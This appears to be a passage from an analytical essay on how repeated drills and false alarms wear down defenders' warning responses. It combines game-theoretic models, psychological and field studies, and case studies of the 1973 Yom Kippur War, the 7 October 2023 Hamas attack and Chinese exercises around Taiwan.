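This example uses the payoffs from that game, in which an unanswered attack gains the opponent 1 and an answered one loses it 9, and adds a cost of 0.05 for each drill. Mobilizations are always visible, and the defender again starts by assigning a 50% probability to hostile intent. In one equilibrium, each of the first thirteen mobilizations has exactly a 5% chance of being an attack, which leaves the defender indifferent about responding. Each one that turns out to be a drill makes hostile intent less likely. After thirteen drills, the probability of hostile intent is down to 2.6%. Even if a hostile opponent were certain to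 attack next, the chance of an attack would be below the 5% threshold, so the defender stops responding. Any hostile opponent that has waited this long attacks on the fourteenth mobilization.

Each drill the opponent waits reduces its payoff by 0.05, so to keep it indifferent between attacking now and later, the chance of a response must fall by half a percentage point per drill, from 6.5% at the first to zero at the fourteenth. A defender can therefore show warning fatigue, meaning a weaker response to alarms after earlier ones proved false, without making any mistake. The counting defender's expected loss is 20.5 units, which combines 11 units from responding with an even chance of losing 19. The equilibrium defender's expected loss is 9.5 units, because the opponent never draws it into a long run of responses.

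As in the alarm game, the defender would do better if it could credibly commit to answering slightly more than 10% of all drills. This would deter every attack, and the defender would lose about 1.4 units over fourteen drills, well below 9.5. The commitment is hard to keep after a long quiet period, when each response looks like a waste. One way to try is to set a floor on the defender's estimate of the attack rate, so that no number of quiet drills can push it lower.

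### When the response itself keeps things quiet

The response to an alert may also be the reason no attack follows. After a terrorism warning over an American holiday weekend passed without an attack, David Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, objected to pundits who said the government had cried wolf. The police officers and guards who turned out may have prevented an attack, in which case the warning was right and the weekend was quiet because of it.

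Suppose the defender's response leads a hostile opponent to call off nine attacks in ten. A quiet outcome is then 90% likely if the opponent is hostile and certain if it is not, so it multiplies the odds of hostile intent by 0.9. If a hostile opponent would certainly attack when the defender does not respond, a quiet outcome without a response rules out hostile intent. Quiet drills that the defender left unanswered should therefore count as much stronger evidence against hostile intent than those it answered, but the counting rule gives both the same weight.

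A weakness of Maxwell's argument is that it would excuse any warning, however baseless. People who receive warnings know this, so they have to judge the person giving them.

### An expert whose warnings have to be believed

In most governments, intelligence agencies see the evidence and issue warnings, but ministers decide whether to respond. Economists call such warnings cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending a message and cannot commit in advance to a rule for when to send one. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) identifies commitment as the difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, the other main theory of how an informed party influences a decision maker.

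An agency that will be blamed for a missed attack has a reason to warn more often than the minister would like, and the minister then discounts its warnings. Exaggeration can therefore make warnings useless even when no adversary interferes. Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* analyzes this problem in banks, which must report suspicious transactions and face fines for failing to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks also report transactions that are barely suspicious, and investigators learn less even though they receive more reports.

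*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) presents the model closest to staged alerts. In each period of the game, an expert receives a noisy private signal about whether the adversary is able to attack. The expert wants to warn the decision maker now but also wants later warnings to be believed. The adversary can delay an attack that it could have carried out, which makes a well-founded warning look false. The decision maker does not see the signal and has to judge a warning by what the expert would gain from sending it and by how earlier warnings turned out.

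Delay increases warning fatigue. It also makes the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because the expert is trying to avoid too many false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that a minister will tolerate six quiet warnings a year, meaning warnings that no attack follows, and that an agency has good grounds for eight warnings. If attacks follow four of those eight, the other four are quiet, and the agency can add two exaggerated warnings without exceeding the minister's limit. If the adversary then holds back in two of the four cases where it would have attacked, the well-founded warnings alone produce six quiet outcomes, which leaves no room for exaggeration.

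Warning less often can help both the agency and the minister. Suppose an attack is feasible in 10% of periods. The agency gets a strong signal in 45% of those periods and 5% of the others, and a weak signal in 45% of those periods and 25% of the others. If it warns only on strong signals, a warning is nine times as likely when an attack is feasible as when it is not, and raises the minister's estimate from 10% to 50%. If it also warns on weak signals, a warning is only three times as likely, and raises the estimate to 25%. A minister who acts at 40% would respond to the agency's warnings in the first case and ignore all of them in the second. Kolb and Conitzer show that a strategic adversary can, on balance, bring the interests of the expert and the decision maker closer together and leave both better off.

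They also show that the expert's ability to exaggerate sometimes benefits both sides. Exaggerated warnings can lead to more defensive action, and an adversary facing better defenses delays more often. In the example, a minister who acts at 20% would also respond to warnings based on weak signals, and so would be on guard in 90% rather than 45% of the periods when an attack is feasible. The adversary would have to wait longer, and its opportunity might pass.

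Whether both sides gain depends on how close the decision maker is to ignoring the warnings and how much the expert cares about being believed later. That concern probably restrains the expert less in nuclear warning, because an officer who thinks a single missed attack would end the country has little reason to hold back a warning to protect future credibility.

Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, study a similar problem in which the audience is the public. When a terrorist postpones an attack because of a warning, people conclude that the warning was false. As a result, even a competent government with no political motives ends up with either long stretches of continuous warning or more attacks when the warning level is low. Some of their results are counterintuitive, like those of the alarm game. Terrorists who are readier to attack may attack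 less often, and a higher cost of issuing warnings can lead to more warnings.

The American color-coded terror alerts resembled the first outcome. Fortune (2015) called the yellow and orange levels a "useless sign of nothingness". In 2011 the government replaced the system with alerts that it would issue only for a specific, credible threat. In December 2015, two weeks after the San Bernardino shooting, it returned to vaguer warnings with a bulletin about a general trend of self-radicalized attackers. Bakshi and Pinker recommend deciding separately whether to warn the public and whether to deploy security forces. A government that can send out more guards without announcing it does not use up the public's patience each time.

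### Experiments on false alarms

The models assume that people respond less after false alarms. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Breznitz studied false alarms with people who were waiting for something unpleasant. An earlier experiment without false alarms shows his method most clearly. Hess and Breznitz told 96 people to expect an unavoidable electric shock in six minutes and used their heart rates as a measure of fear. Half of them also did a stressful task from the fourth minute until thirty seconds before the shock. When the task ended, they relaxed, and their heart rates showed less fear of the shock than those of the people who had only waited. So a person's reaction to a threat depends on the events of the last few minutes as well as on the threat.

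The experiments in *Cry Wolf* began with a simple threat. Breznitz then varied the spacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, let subjects protect themselves, sometimes under time pressure, and tested whether explaining a false alarm restored credibility. He found that false alarms strongly and reliably reduced subjects' responses to later warnings. But these subjects had only the warnings to go on, and the effect should be strongest under those conditions.

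*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a recent driving experiment, measured how a false alert affects drivers' reactions to later true ones. Each driver received three alerts about an approaching emergency vehicle, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was true reacted to it after 1.58 seconds on average. Drivers who had already received a false alert took 8.45 seconds to react to their first true one and 3.95 seconds to react to their second. Among drivers who got the false alert between two true ones, reaction time rose from 1.57 to 3.6 seconds, but the increase was not statistically significant. A false alert seems to slow reactions most when people have not yet received a true one.

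The kind of error a system makes also matters. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, early warning sounds that were 80% reliable helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when the only errors were in timing. In a second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the sounds did not help, however reliable they were. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

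Animals that can check whether an alarm is real also stop responding to false ones. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* describes an experiment in which researchers played recorded alarm calls to Australian magpies. When there was no snake, the birds spent 59% of their time vigilant after the first call and 9% after the eighth. When there was a snake, the figures were 72% and 56%, a difference too small to count as a decline. The birds heard the same number of calls in both cases, so repetition alone does not explain the drop when there was no snake.

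### Field studies

Outside the laboratory, the clearest null result comes from air traffic control, where controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) reconstructed 495 alerts from radar tracks and recorded whether and how fast controllers reacted. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

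Controllers at centers with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or reacted more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, compared five facilities and also found that those with higher false alert rates did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

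The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, so they did not need the alert to identify a conflict. About half of their alerts were also true. The share of false alerts can be much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace over eleven months, and experts judged 313 of them false. The researchers worry that controllers might come to disregard such a system, but two true alerts are too few to measure whether controllers still respond to them. Nobody can measure this for nuclear warning crews either, because they have never had a true alert.

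The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Oddly, residents who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

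By contrast, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings become less effective at triggering early action over time when a hazard has a high false alarm ratio. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research program Bushfire CRC, objects that people take warning fatigue for granted. It notes that in 2010 the US National Weather Service was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent.

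The southeastern result suggests one reason studies might disagree, which is that people cannot tire of false alarms they have not noticed. A tornado warning covers a large area, and a resident who hears one and sees no tornado may assume it touched down somewhere else. A siren that goes off by mistake in a small town is much easier to recognize as a false alarm. In Carnation, Washington, where this has happened repeatedly, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

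A military staff knows exactly how many of its alerts were not followed by an attack, which makes it more like the people of Carnation than the tornado survey's respondents. Like the air traffic controllers, it also has other sources of information. How much it tires of alerts probably depends on whether it can use those sources to tell a drill from an attack.

### From accidental false alarms to staged ones

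Nobody staged the false alarms in these studies to deceive the people who heard them. The studies can still show how, and how fast, people's behavior changes after false alarms, but not whether the change is a mistake, because that depends on why the alarms were false. A resident who responds less to a siren with a faulty circuit is being reasonable, since the fault will probably recur. A general who reduces his response to a neighbor's mobilizations by the same amount may be making the error in the counting example.

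Averages in field studies are also a poor guide to how crews will respond at the moment an opponent chooses. Suppose crews respond properly to 95% of alarms and poorly to the remaining 5%, perhaps on the last night of a long exercise. A tornado arrives at a random time, when crews are usually ready. An opponent who can tell when crews have tired waits for that night. It can also choose which of several defenders to test, and can call off a sequence of drills that isn't working. A study that finds no effect from accidental false alarms is therefore less reassuring about staged ones than it looks. A finding that accidental alarms do weaken the response carries over better, because an opponent who can choose when to strike should do at least as well as one who strikes at random.

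Staged alerts are also harder to recognize as false. An air traffic controller who gets an alert about two aircraft that are clearly diverging can dismiss it and learn something about the alerting system. In a staged mobilization, the tanks and fuel trucks are real, and the warning system reports them correctly. Better sensors would not help, because the defender misjudges the opponent's intention.

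People's habits in answering alarms make the opponent's task easier. Laboratory subjects often answer about the same share of alarms as turn out to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. In the alarm game, a crew that did this would answer 1% of alarms, far below the 11% needed to deter an attack.

Staged alerts can also work without changing anyone's beliefs. Attackers on computer networks sometimes set off a flood of alerts so that analysts have no time to look at the one that matters. Reserves that have been mobilized eleven times may have used up their budget or their employers' patience, even if their commander still thinks the twelfth alert is as dangerous as the first. Defenders can protect against this by spending less time and money on each response, but not by estimating the rate of attack correctly.

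Finally, recovery works differently. In the driving experiment, a single true alert cut the delay by more than half, but in a sequence of staged alerts, the first true alert is the attack itself.

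## Staged and repeated alerts in 1973, 2023 and around Taiwan

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Five Egyptian infantry divisions crossed the Suez Canal against about 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts. On the Golan Heights, five Syrian divisions with 1,400 tanks faced two Israeli brigades with 177 tanks. Reservists made up 80% of the Israeli army and needed time to reach the front, so the defense plan counted on at least two days' warning from military intelligence. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Israel received definite warning about ten hours before the attack.

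### Sadat's threats and the exercise of October 1973

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been threatening war for two years. He had called 1971 the "year of decisions", but it passed without war. Penney, in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a CIA historian's survey of declassified documents, writes that Sadat had "cried wolf" many times. Analysts could therefore reasonably take the maneuvers near the canal and the Golan for the drills they had seen in earlier years.

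The most specific warning before October came that April, when Ashraf Marwan, a spy for Israel and son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, sent the code word for imminent war and said the attack would come in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence put the probability at "very low", but the army called up a limited number of reservists and moved a few units forward. No war came, and the analysts who had dismissed the warning could say they had been right. This effect on reputations probably mattered more than the expense of the alert, which popular accounts emphasize.

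When the Egyptian exercise ended in May, many of the artillery units, much of the bridging equipment and the anti-aircraft missiles stayed near the canal instead of returning to base. In October, Israel could not see Egypt move them forward because they were already there.

The next exercise, Tahrir 41, began on 1 October, and the Egyptian press announced that it would end on the 7th. Egypt called up reserves, canceled leave and moved ammunition to the canal. Almost nobody in the army knew that the exercise was cover for an attack. Israel later surveyed 4,000 captured soldiers and found only one who had known the date of the attack by 3 October. Of 18 captured colonels, four knew by the 4th. Anyone listening to these units' conversations would have heard men who thought they were preparing for an exercise.

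Many retellings add that Egypt had mobilized about twenty times that year. Neither Penney nor the Brookings history gives a count, so the number is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if correct, it would not explain much. In the previous section's counting example, twenty mobilizations without an attack lower the estimate from 10% to 3.3%. Evidence that is a little over three times as likely before a war as before a drill would cancel that reduction.

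Israel had stronger evidence than that. On 5 October, Soviet transport aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers from Egypt and Syria, which made little sense if Tahrir 41 was only an exercise. Israel also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets were evacuating the families because they expected an attack on Israel. If such an evacuation is twenty times as likely before a war as before a drill, it would raise an estimated 3.3% probability of war to 41%. Israeli military intelligence still wrote that the probability of war was low.

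The main rival explanation is a belief that Israeli analysts called "the concept". Marwan had told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Sadat would not fight without Arab partners and a way to counter Israel's air force, meaning bombers able to reach Israeli airfields and Scud missiles able to threaten Tel Aviv. Israeli analysts also believed that the Arab armies were so inferior that they would avoid war for years.

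The timing supports this explanation. At the end of 1972, before the spring alert and long before Tahrir 41, military intelligence had already put the probability of a canal crossing in 1973 at "close to zero", so repeated drills could not have lowered it much. The estimate also did not change when the reasons for it disappeared. After April, Marwan reported that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for a short advance into Sinai, and in August the Soviet Union delivered the Scuds. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, blamed "doctrinaire adherence" to the concept.

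Repetition did harm by giving analysts an innocent explanation for the build-up. At a meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir on 3 October, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, attributed the Egyptian activity to an exercise and reminded her that his service had been right in May.

Being right in May was weak evidence. An analyst who thought war 5% likely would have given peace a 95% chance, and one who thought war 50% likely would have given peace a 50% chance, so the quiet month favored the first analyst by only 1.9 to 1. It was also unclear why May had stayed quiet. Penney notes that negotiations had seemingly averted an attack. If so, Sadat had been willing to fight and had put it off, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Shalev drew.

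The Syrian build-up didn't match the spring's either. Syria had 850 tanks forward, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two in May. Shalev attributed this to Syrian fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down 13 Syrian fighters in an air battle on 13 September.

Tahrir 41 was certainly a deliberate deception, but the case that the earlier drills and threats were also meant to deceive is weaker. Sadat may have been practicing, pressing the great powers for a settlement, or preparing for a war that he then postponed. In a May 1973 estimate, the CIA judged his threats consistent with both preparing to fight and applying diplomatic pressure. The earlier alerts would have made Tahrir 41 more convincing whatever their purpose.

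Comparing each exercise closely with the last might have worked better than counting exercises. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, made such comparisons. By September it had concluded that Egypt would attack in early October, partly because Egyptian communications security had changed. Its analysts sensed that something differed from previous exercises. Two days before the war, the agency took the unusual step of sending a briefer to persuade the CIA, whose analysts took the signals as further evidence of an exercise.

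Some of Keeley's account may be hindsight, because it relies largely on the agency's own histories and the intercept reports remain secret. An official American postmortem from December 1973 described the evidence as plentiful but not conclusive. The agency was also sending about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts had time to read. But the account is plausible, because an army that hides a coming war from its own colonels may still have to change its codes for it.

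The measure that helped Israel most did not depend on a better estimate of the risk of war, because it was small enough to be worth taking even if war was unlikely. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan had secretly flown to Israel and warned Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan thought war unlikely but began sending another armored brigade to the Golan. This doubled the number of Israeli tanks there, and the Brookings history credits it with preventing defeat on that front.

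### The night before 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the militant group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army and the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, published their inquiries in early 2025. Each was investigating itself and had reason to present its mistakes as understandable, but the two inquiries agree on much of what happened the night before the attack.

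Shortly before the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas operatives in Gaza switched on phones with Israeli SIM cards. The Shin Bet counted about 45, only about a fifth more than in two earlier activations. Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025), citing the agency's summary, reports earlier counts of 38 during the autumn holidays of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, neither followed by an attack. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents dismissed the new activation because it resembled the earlier ones.

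The army inquiry found that at least five warning signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza border. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) describes them using details that the military censor cleared in November 2026. Besides the SIM cards, the signs included unusual movements by Hamas rocket units, changes in the deployment of anti-tank forces, suspicious behavior by senior officials, and movement near a bunker belonging to Mohammed Deif, the Hamas military chief. Israeli intelligence had detected Deif entering a tunnel that Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

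Officers found an explanation for each sign, mainly that something similar had happened in earlier weeks, months or years. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that they also thought Hamas might be nervous because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate its leaders. This was partly true, since captured documents later showed that Hamas did fear an Israeli strike after the holidays.

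Assessing the signs one at a time understates how much they raise the probability together. Suppose the chance of a full invasion that night was 0.1% before any signs, and each sign was twice as likely before an invasion as on another night. One sign raises the probability to 0.2%. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 32 and raise it to 3.1%. The real signs were not independent, since a drill or a fear of assassination could have produced several together, so the true factor would be lower. But the officers still needed one estimate based on all five signs, and the army inquiry found that nobody made a structured assessment that night.

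The quiet on the border also misled them. There had been violent protests along the fence on Fridays that summer, but Friday, 6 October, was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to write in the daily report. Some commanders had brought their children to the base for the holiday, and others took the chance to leave the area after many tense weekends.

The quiet also had an innocent explanation. *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024), a press reconstruction that predates the inquiries, reports that Israel had signaled concessions after the protests, including more work permits. On 29 September the group behind the protests announced that it had achieved its goals, and the army released the reinforcements it had sent to the border. At about 1 a.m. on 7 October, the Shin Bet's southern region wrote that a series of signs suggested preparations for an attack, but that a recent understanding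 made Hamas unlikely to want escalation.

At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that the activity "may point to an offensive action". At 4:30 its director met the regional heads, and they considered the possibility of a raid or a kidnapping. A small special forces team went south. The army did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division. The attack began at 6:29, and 157 of those soldiers died in the battle.

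The officers' estimate did rise during the night, from a drill to a limited infiltration, but only among the possibilities they had in mind. Israeli intelligence had obtained versions of Hamas's actual invasion plan in 2018 and 2022, but the Shin Bet never made it a scenario to prepare for, and named this as one of the main causes of the failure. By Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that, according to the army inquiry, nobody had discussed "what if we're wrong?" in years of assessing Hamas. The belief that Hamas would not invade resembles the Israeli concept of 1973, and in both cases precedent made the evidence against the belief look routine.

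### Why the army stayed quiet

Intelligence officers also wanted to hide from Hamas that they were watching the SIM cards. The army inquiry found that they put too much weight on this, and that soldiers could have been readier without any risk to the sources. In the press article *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, Ilnai (2026) cites people close to the events and unpublished investigations. He reports that the Shin Bet had planted the cards in Gaza in a long and expensive operation. He also reports that commanders ordered their staff to avoid conspicuous measures, and that a senior air force officer went back to sleep after a brigadier general told him to do nothing with "a high signature".

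The wish to protect a source raises the probability of attack at which a defender should act on an alarm. Suppose a false alert does 1 unit of harm and a timely response to a real attack prevents 99. The defender should then act at a probability of 1%. If acting also exposes a source worth 9 units, the threshold rises to 10/109, or about 9%. The 3.1% from the example above exceeds the first threshold but not the second. Quiet measures avoid exposing the source. Soldiers can wake, dress and load their weapons inside a base without Hamas noticing, but according to Ilnai's earlier account, nobody ordered even that.

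Eli Zeira, then head of military intelligence, faced a similar choice in 1973. He would not activate certain listening devices in Egypt because the Egyptians might find them. The Agranat Commission objected that a source loses all its value if concern for protecting it prevents its use when needed. The planted SIM cards had much the same purpose as the devices, since they were meant to warn of a raid by Hamas's assault force.

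Before a conference call at 3:30 a.m., Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing." He worried about a beach landing and a tunnel into Israel, and asked for reinforcements at both places. No soldiers went to the tunnel, and the head of Southern Command decided that the squad already assigned to the beach was enough. Halevi apparently received the call only because he had been angry with his staff some weeks before. They had let him sleep through a vague warning about an assassination attempt, and a bomb then exploded on the target's cycling route.

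### Whether Hamas meant the earlier activations to mislead

Israeli officers classed the earlier SIM card activations as drills. Later evidence suggests that they were more serious.

| Period | Devices, by the Shin Bet's count | What Hamas was doing, by later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn holidays 2022 | 38 | Seemed ready to attack, then postponed |
| Ramadan 2023 | 37 | Planned an attack for Passover, then canceled it |
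| October 2023 | about 45 | Attacked |

The account of 2022 comes from captured minutes described in The Times of Israel's *Discarded plan aimed to bring down Tel Aviv's Azrieli Towers*. The minutes don't explain why Hamas waited, but there are signs that it wanted help from Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran backs. For 2023, Siasat's *Hamas onslaught was originally planned for April 5* relays an Israeli television report, citing unnamed soldiers, that Hamas called off the attack after Israel raised its alert level. The army then recorded the episode as a false alarm. This is thin evidence on its own, but the Shin Bet inquiry also concluded that Hamas had considered attacking in both periods.

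If so, the officers drew the wrong lesson from the precedents. Suppose they had at first thought the activations were equally likely to be all routine tests or all part of real preparations, and that Hamas's leaders would carry out an attack after one in three real preparations. They would have put the chance of an attack at about 17% for the first activation and, after two without an attack, at 10% for the third. If they had known that the first two accompanied real preparations, they would have put it at 33% for the third. They could not have known this without access to Hamas's deliberations, but they could have recorded the two cases as "no attack, reason unknown" instead of as drills.

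Hamas planned to wear down Israeli attention. *Secret Hamas records given to 'Post' expose covert deception plan* (Bob, 2026) describes a document dated 13 September 2022 that proposes summoning the fighters of the Nukhba, Hamas's assault force, "repeatedly and in different ways", until Israel could no longer identify the moment of attack. The document also recommends more frequent drills near the border and more visits there by senior commanders.

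Bergman and Robovitch (2026), writing in Hebrew, trace Hamas's deception to a 2016 plan and describe deliberately noisy training that Israeli officers took for showing off. They also quote minutes from January 2023 in which Hamas's inner military council agreed to put off small clashes until the "big project". Hamas therefore probably wanted a quiet border in October, though the violent protests a few weeks earlier don't fully fit that policy.

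These captured documents warrant some caution because Israeli military intelligence supplied the ones Bob describes, and a brilliant deception is a more comfortable explanation for its failure than ordinary inattention. Still, the Shin Bet admitted that it had not done enough to explore the possibility of deception.

The SIM cards differ from the drills because Hamas could use them to mislead Israel only if it knew that Israel was watching them, and the Israeli commanders' caution that night shows that they thought Hamas did not know. The activations were more likely a by-product of repeated orders to summon fighters, who would switch on their phones each time. The Shin Bet would then see a series of harmless-looking activations whether or not Hamas intended it. The September 2022 document came only weeks before that autumn's activation, which fits this reading but does not prove it.

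Press accounts differ on the numbers. Bergman and Robovitch report 100 cards on Yom Kippur in 2022, while the Shin Bet reports 38 for that season. *Israel Hayom*'s *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) claims that many more cards were activated in 2023 than before, across a wider area, which the Shin Bet's figures contradict. The press may have counted cards where the agency counted devices, or covered different days. The Jordanian newspaper *Assabeel* (2026), relaying a report in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, counts 13 earlier "false alarms". That total may mix different kinds of events, including attacks that Hamas really meant to carry out.

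If the Shin Bet's count is right, no rule based on the number of cards would have distinguished October from the earlier occasions. A rule that combined all the signs and treated the captured invasion plan as a possibility would have had a better chance. The army's investigators thought an alert would probably have gone out if a single authority had had all the information.

### Chinese drills around Taiwan

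Nobody yet knows how the military activity around Taiwan will end. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's defense ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese aircraft in its air defense identification zone, the area where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. The yearly total rose from about 380 in 2020 to more than 3,000 in both 2024 and 2025.

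China has also held larger, named exercises. During one in October 2024, the ministry counted a record 153 aircraft in about a day. China held two more in 2025, Strait Thunder in April and Justice Mission at the end of December, when the ministry counted 130 aircraft in a day. China announced both on the day they began, and no attack followed either one.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned in February 2025 that China's exercises around Taiwan were nearing the point where one could hide preparations for an attack. The worry is partly that observers will stop reacting, but drills can also shorten the warning even if everyone stays alert. Suppose an invasion needs thirty days of visible preparation and Taiwan needs fourteen to mobilize. If Chinese forces carry out the first twenty days of preparation in every large drill, only the last ten days would distinguish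 an invasion from a drill. Taiwan would then have to start mobilizing during the drill, when the evidence of an invasion is no stronger than it was in the previous one. Egypt gained the same advantage by leaving its bridging equipment at the canal after May 1973.

The drills have other plausible purposes. An invasion of Taiwan would be extremely complicated, so forces that want to be able to carry one out have to practice, even if their government never orders it. China also uses drills to put pressure on Taiwan. It held large ones after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in August 2022, and after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024.

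China can intimidate people in Taiwan with drills only if they pay attention, whereas lulling them requires that they ignore the drills. The large exercises, which are named, publicized and timed to political events, look more like coercion. The steady daily flights are better suited to making military activity seem normal, though they also train pilots and tire the Taiwanese air force. China's leaders may not have chosen among these purposes, and they do not need to, because any habits the drills have created would help them if they decided to attack.

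There is little sign so far that repetition has lowered the Taiwanese government's estimate of the likelihood of attack. It extended compulsory military service from four months to a year in 2024, and in 2025 its forces began practicing a rapid switch from peacetime duties to combat. But repetition has changed how its forces respond. In 2021 a Taiwanese official said that the air force no longer sent up fighters for every incursion and often tracked the aircraft with ground-based missile units instead. This saves fuel and spares crews, so Taiwan can keep responding through thousands of flights.

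Counting past drills will not help Taiwan much in judging whether the next one is cover for an invasion. Something that an invasion requires and a drill does not would be more useful evidence, as the Soviet evacuation was in 1973. Examples might include large stocks of blood near the coast or a sudden effort to move money out of reach of sanctions. China could stage some of these too, but that would be more burdensome than another day of flights.

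### Alerts that lulled nobody

Historians study 1973 and 2023 because the attacks surprised the defender. They have much less reason to write about repeated drills that ended peacefully or attacks the defender saw coming. A collection of famous surprises will therefore make repetition look more effective than it is.

Imagine 200 series of repeated drills, of which four end in an attack and two of those attacks surprise the defender. A historian who studies only the two surprises will find repeated drills before both. For a defender facing a new series, the chance of a surprise attack is 1%, and the chance of any attack is 2%. To learn whether the drills helped the attackers, the historian would also need to study attacks that had no drills beforehand. If ten out of twenty of those were also surprises, the drills made no difference.

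Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a counterexample. Russia massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021, withdrew some of them, and massed troops there again that autumn while describing the activity as exercises. The United States publicly predicted the invasion weeks in advance. The earlier withdrawal did not stop American analysts from believing the later evidence, although many European governments were more skeptical.

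Some of the missing cases are in the records but misclassified. If Hamas did call off an attack at Passover in 2023 because Israel raised its alert, that alert was a success, but the army recorded it as a false alarm. May 1973 may be another such case. Anyone who estimates the effect of repeated alerts from a defender's own files will then overstate how many were false alarms, which is the mistake the opponent wants the defender to make.

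## Attacking when the defender expects calm

A defender that adjusts its prior to circumstances lowers it when relations improve, when talks are under way or when nothing has happened for a long time. It then needs stronger evidence before it acts, and an opponent can often tell when this is the case. Suppose the defender acts once the probability of attack reaches 10%, which is odds of one to nine. If its prior is one in 1,000, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111, but if it lowers its prior to one in 100,000, it needs a ratio of about 11,000.

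The imaginary missile sensor from the first section, with a likelihood ratio of 9,900, falls between the two. In the tense period, an alarm from it means a 91% chance of attack, and the defender responds. In the calm period, the sensor is just as accurate, but the same alarm means a 9% chance of attack, and the defender does nothing.

### When calm is more dangerous than tension

Most quarrels that lead to attacks come to a head in tense periods, but the opponent can wait for calm before it strikes. A lower prior in calm is therefore reasonable only if the opponent doesn't delay too many of its attacks. Suppose a fifth of all days are tense and the opponent makes 80% of its decisions to attack on those days. If it always struck at once, a tense day would be 16 times as dangerous as a calm one. If it held back three-quarters of the attacks it decided on during tense days until calm returned,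 tense and calm days would be equally dangerous. If it held back nine-tenths, a calm day would be almost three times as dangerous as a tense one.

Waiting to attack until the defender expects calm only works for an opponent whose reason for attacking outlasts the crisis. A government that wants territory can wait for a quiet month, but one that is considering a strike because it expects to be struck first cannot wait while that fear lasts, and it loses its reason to attack once the fear passes.

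The alarm game from the second section makes the same point more sharply, because a crisis that raises the attacker's gain does not change the equilibrium attack rate. If the opponent would profit from an unanswered attack in both calm and tension, the defender should assume the same rate in both. Assuming a rate a hundred times lower in calm makes sense only if calm shows that the opponent would not want to attack even if nobody responded.

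An opponent can wait for a time when the defender expects calm, or create that expectation. Waiting requires no lie, so the defender has no deception to uncover. Holidays are the simplest example. If 5% of days are holidays and a quarter of surprise attacks fall on them, then a holiday multiplies the odds of attack by five, yet most staffs send people home. Creating the expectation requires an action, such as agreeing to talks or keeping a border quiet, as Hamas probably did in October 2023. The defender can then ask how often an opponent planning an attack would do the same thing. If it would do so as often as a peaceful opponent, the action has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not lower the prior.

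### Saving surprise for high stakes

Sometimes an adversary is quiet because it is waiting for a better opportunity. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated the means of surprise as a resource that its owner may lose by using it. His examples include double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden departures from standard operating procedures. A government that feeds a lie through a double agent will probably expose the agent, so it has to decide whether to do so now or wait in case a more important occasion arises.

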